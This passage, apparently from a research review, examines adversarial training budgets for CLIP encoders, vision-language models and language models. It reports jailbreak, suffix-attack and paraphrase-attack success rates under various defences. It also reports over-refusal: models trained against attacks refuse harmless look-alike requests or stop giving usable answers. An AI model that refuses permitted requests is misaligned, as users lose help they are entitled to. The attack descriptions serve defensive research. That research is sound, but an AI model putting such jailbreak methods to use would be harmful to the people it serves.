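They fine-tuned the same large CLIP model with both methods at two budgets, using ten-step PGD and two passes through ImageNet. The table shows average accuracy on 13 other datasets under two adaptive PGD attacks from AutoAttack.

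| Encoder and training budget | Clean | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Doubling the training budget lowers clean accuracy by about six points for both methods. With TeCoA, the model trained at the tested budget is more robust in each column. With FARE, the model trained at 4/255 is more robust even at 2/255. The usual argument for equal training and test budgets may apply less to FARE, because its loss measures how far the vector moves, not whether the class changes.

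PCAM, a dataset of tissue images in two classes, distorts these averages. FARE trained at 4/255 scores 50.0% on it without an attack and 50.2% with one, about what a model would score by giving every image the same answer. Without PCAM, the gain at 4/255 from the larger budget shrinks from 11.9 to 10.2 points for FARE and from 4.9 to 3.0 points for TeCoA.

The loss of clean accuracy also varies between datasets. On a dataset of car models, FARE lowers clean accuracy from 77.9% to 70.5% at 2/255 and 63.8% at 4/255. On STL-10, whose classes are much broader, accuracy falls only from 99.3% to 98.5% and 96.0%. On ImageNet, the fine-tuning dataset, TeCoA at 2/255 raises clean accuracy from 74.9% to 80.2%, so testing only on ImageNet would miss the loss on other datasets.

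### Robust encoders inside larger systems

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested these encoders in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, averaging the scores on two captioning and two question-answering tasks. In LLaVA, raising FARE's training budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered the clean score from 71.1 to 65.0 and raised the score under a 2/255 attack from 33.2 to 36.2. In OpenFlamingo, the same change lowered the score under a 2/255 attack from 19.7 to 18.4. The best training budget for an encoder can therefore depend on the model that uses it.

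Training the encoder at 2/255 was nearly enough to stop a more specific attack at 4/255, in which the attacker tries to make LLaVA output an exact sentence. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded, each using 10,000 steps. With encoders trained at 2/255, five succeeded against TeCoA and three against FARE, and with encoders trained at 4/255 none did. Forcing an exact sentence is much harder than causing any error.

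An encoder trained with FARE at 4/255 gave LLaVA some protection against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with harmful requests, even when images were altered by up to 32/255. With these images, LLaVA complied with 28 of 40 requests using the original encoder and 16 using the FARE encoder. With unaltered images, it complied with 12 and 13, respectively. Schlarmann and colleagues caution that the attack may be too weak to measure the true robustness.

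### Later CLIP methods and their budgets

Budgets for CLIP have mostly stayed between 1/255 and 4/255. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) compares encoders fine-tuned at those two values and evaluates them with ten-step PGD at 4/255. On STL-10, the larger budget raises FARE's robust accuracy from 10.1% to 17.7% and lowers its clean accuracy from 91.8% to 89.1%. On CIFAR-10, it raises robust accuracy from 2.0% to 5.5% and clean accuracy from 74.5% to 78.5%. The gain in clean accuracy is unusual and could come from differences in other training settings.

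*AGFT* (2026) fine-tunes a smaller CLIP model at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) mainly uses 1/255 and reports a mean robustness gain of 6.4% over FARE. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tests at the larger budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 and reports gains over FARE of only 1.2% and 1.4%.

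Gradient masking is a problem here too. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports average robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255 of 7.1% for the TGA-ZSR method and 8.7% for its own. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports an average of only 0.02% for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack at 2/255. The datasets and training runs may differ, but a model's true robust accuracy cannot be higher at a larger budget. The lead over TGA-ZSR under PGD is therefore weak evidence of greater robustness.

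CLIP's text encoder needs a different kind of budget because its attacker changes characters rather than pixels. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) gives the example of "three teddy bears" becoming "tree teddy beans". Training against stronger attacks of this kind made the text encoder more robust but considerably lowered accuracy on images. Accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers constrained the attack, which then produced misspellings such as "8hree teddy bears". The unconstrained attack can change what a caption means, much as a large pixel budget can turn one digit into another.

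### A radius in embedding space

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Searching for harmful token sequences during training is slow because tokens cannot change gradually. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attack the embeddings instead, with ten gradient steps. Each token i gets its own perturbation:

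$$\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\bar e$$

where ē is the average length of the model's token embeddings. With ε = 0.05, the attack can move every embedding by 5% of the average length. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) defines the radius in nearly the same way and trains GPT-2, a small language model, at 0.05, 0.075 and 0.10.

This radius cannot be translated into a number of changed words. As *MixAT* (2025) notes, a perturbed embedding generally matches no token. Real substitutions are also much larger than the radius. If two embeddings have average length and point at right angles to each other, the distance between them is 1.41 times that length, or 28 times a radius of 0.05 of that length. Swapping one of these tokens for the other therefore moves the input far outside the ball that the model trained on. Only experiments can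 show whether training inside the ball protects against real text.

The training loss has three parts. The first rewards refusing harmful requests under attack, the second penalizes harmful answers to them, and the third rewards the usual helpful answers to ordinary requests. Without the third part, the model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything, which is the language-model counterpart of an image classifier that always gives the same label.

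Perturbations can also go into a model's activations, the vectors it computes in its inner layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed four layers, each with its own l-2 limit, and chose the limits by trying several values. On Llama-3-8B, a suffix attack succeeded 19.7% of the time before training, 3.9% after refusal training without perturbations, and 0.9% after refusal training with perturbations to both embeddings and activations. The perturbations made a larger difference against an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, which succeeded 14.3% of the time after refusal training alone and 3.3% with them. These results cover only the chosen limits, so they do not show how robustness changes with the radius. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024)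 replaces the search within the ball with an approximation that takes less compute, removing a feature of the activations associated with refusal.

### Refusal and usefulness as the radius grows

Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma, a two-billion-parameter model, at radii from 0.00125 to 0.3, and also varied another training setting. They measured robustness by the loss of a suffix attack, which is high when the attack fails, and usefulness by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They report that a larger radius makes the model more robust but less useful. The most robust model scored zero on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, so it had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

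The paper's appendix says that usefulness rises as the radius grows, but its main text and figure both show the opposite. The radius for one Gemma model is 0.1 in the text and 0.3 in the table of settings. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between the losses of embedding attacks and suffix attacks, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points.

The effect of a given radius varies a lot between models. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained six models with Xhonneux and colleagues' method at a radius of 0.05. For each model before and after training, the table shows how often a suffix attack succeeded and how often a judge preferred the model's answers to an older model's.

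| Model | Attack success | Win rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

Mistral's win rate falls by 75 points and Qwen's by 14. Fu and Wang also added a penalty that evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. Vicuna's win rate was then 65.1%, and the attack success rate was 16.4%. But they also lowered the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1. Like β in TRADES, that weight could change the balance between win rate and attack success even at the same radius.

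They also prove, for a simplified linear model, an upper bound on the error under attack. The part of the bound that depends on the radius is proportional to

$$\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}$$

where the σ are the embedding matrix's singular values. With that matrix held fixed, a larger ε lowers the bound, but ε matters only if it is not much smaller than the smallest singular value. If every singular value were 1, a radius of 0.05 would change the denominator from 1 to 1.000006. The theorem gives a reason why embedding attacks might help against other attacks, but no guidance on choosing a radius, since it does not include the cost to usefulness.

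*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) tests a defence meant to keep a model safe when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. It varies the strength of an embedding perturbation and keeps the other settings fixed. A moderation system generally flags fewer outputs as the strength increases, down to 30% at the largest strength, 4.0. A keyword-based harm score is lowest at 2.0, and the refusal rate goes up and down. Counting refusals alone could therefore lead to a different choice of strength than checking what the model writes.

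### Moving the ball instead of enlarging it

*MixAT* reports that models trained with embedding perturbations remain vulnerable to paraphrases. It tests 40 harmful requests with several attacks and counts a request as broken if any attack succeeds. For Zephyr-7B, training with embedding perturbations left 70% of requests broken. The model answered 50.8% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 98.8% before this training.

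The paper's own method, also called MixAT, first replaces some harmful requests with persuasive paraphrases and then perturbs the embeddings, so the perturbation ball is sometimes centered on a paraphrase instead of the original request. In a shorter training run, using paraphrases in a tenth of the batches lowered the share of requests on which attacks succeeded from 75% to 22.5%, and using them in half lowered it to 15%. For this kind of attack, the choice of texts to perturb may matter more than the radius.

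Compliance with harmless requests also improved, to 74.0%, but this figure is unreliable because three training runs that differed only in random seed gave 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4%. Repeating the attacks on the embedding-trained Zephyr model also gave varied results (70%, 40% and 55%), so comparing two radii would need several runs at each.

### Suffix length as a budget

A suffix attack adds tokens to the end of a harmful request to make the model comply. The number of added tokens, M, limits the attacker much as ε does for pixels. But a larger ε permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, while an attacker who must add exactly 40 tokens cannot use a 20-token suffix. An attack therefore need not succeed more often as the suffix grows.

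*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding et al., 2025) argues that training on suffixes of length about √M protects against suffixes of length M. By this rule, if training on suffixes of 10 tokens protects against suffixes of 100, training on 20 protects against 400.

Their theorem concerns a transformer with a single linear attention layer, which learns to solve regression problems from examples in its input. Each input contains N points with d features, labelled by a hidden linear rule, followed by a point whose label the model must predict. The attacker inserts M extra points before the final one and can move each by a limited l-2 distance. After idealized training against M_train such points, the error against M_test is at most

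$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

The last term stays the same if M_test quadruples and M_train doubles, which gives the square-root rule. The proof assumes the attack is not much longer than the original input and that the distance limit grows with √d. It also replaces the true training loss with an upper bound that is easier to solve.

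The bound is too loose to show that the trained model is useful. Before simplification, it is at least 2Tr(Λ), where Tr(Λ) is the total variance of the features. A model that always predicts zero has an expected error of ½Tr(Λ), whatever the attacker does. With 20 independent features of variance 1, the bound is at least 40, while always predicting zero gives an error of 10.

Fu and colleagues trained five language models with seven or eight billion parameters on adversarial suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When they used the same attack as in training, its success rate had a correlation above 0.7 with √M_test/M_train for every model, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths in the attack and in training. Training with 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate by at least 30% in every setting, even against 120-token suffixes. For Vicuna,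 this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

A ratio with an exponent other than the square root might fit the results just as well, because the training lengths vary tenfold and the square roots of the test lengths only about fivefold. Comparing several exponents directly would be a better test. The correlation also disappears for some other suffix attacks, partly because training reduced their success almost to zero.

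Training on longer suffixes did not consistently help against an attack that rewrites the whole request. The attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 84% to 53% after training at length 5 and to 42% at length 20, but was 55% at length 50. The theorem also deals with small movements of numerical points and with prediction error, whereas attacks on these models choose among tokens and try to produce harmful answers. The theorem is best read as a reason to try short suffixes.

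### Which lessons carry over

The tradeoff between robustness and ordinary performance clearly applies to these models too, as does the need for strong and varied attacks. The advice to train at the tested budget applies less well, since it holds for TeCoA but not for FARE. It also has no direct meaning when training uses distances between embeddings and the attacker uses words. Suffix lengths can be compared directly because training and testing both count tokens, and a smaller training budget seems to work reasonably well against the same type of attack.

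Budget schedules are mostly untested for vision-language and language models. Ramps helped when Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP-type image encoders for a single task, but Schlarmann and colleagues used fixed budgets for zero-shot classification. Among language models, a ramp might help those, such as Mistral, that lose much of their usefulness at a fixed radius. Testing this would require comparing the ramp with a fixed-radius baseline that has the same average radius and the same weight on the adversarial loss.

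Per-example radii are also an open question. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) places its method among those that treat training signals unequally, but changing an example's weight does not change its radius. A shared radius already affects tokens unequally. If the radius is 5% of the average embedding length, a token whose embedding is half the average length can move by 10% of its own length.
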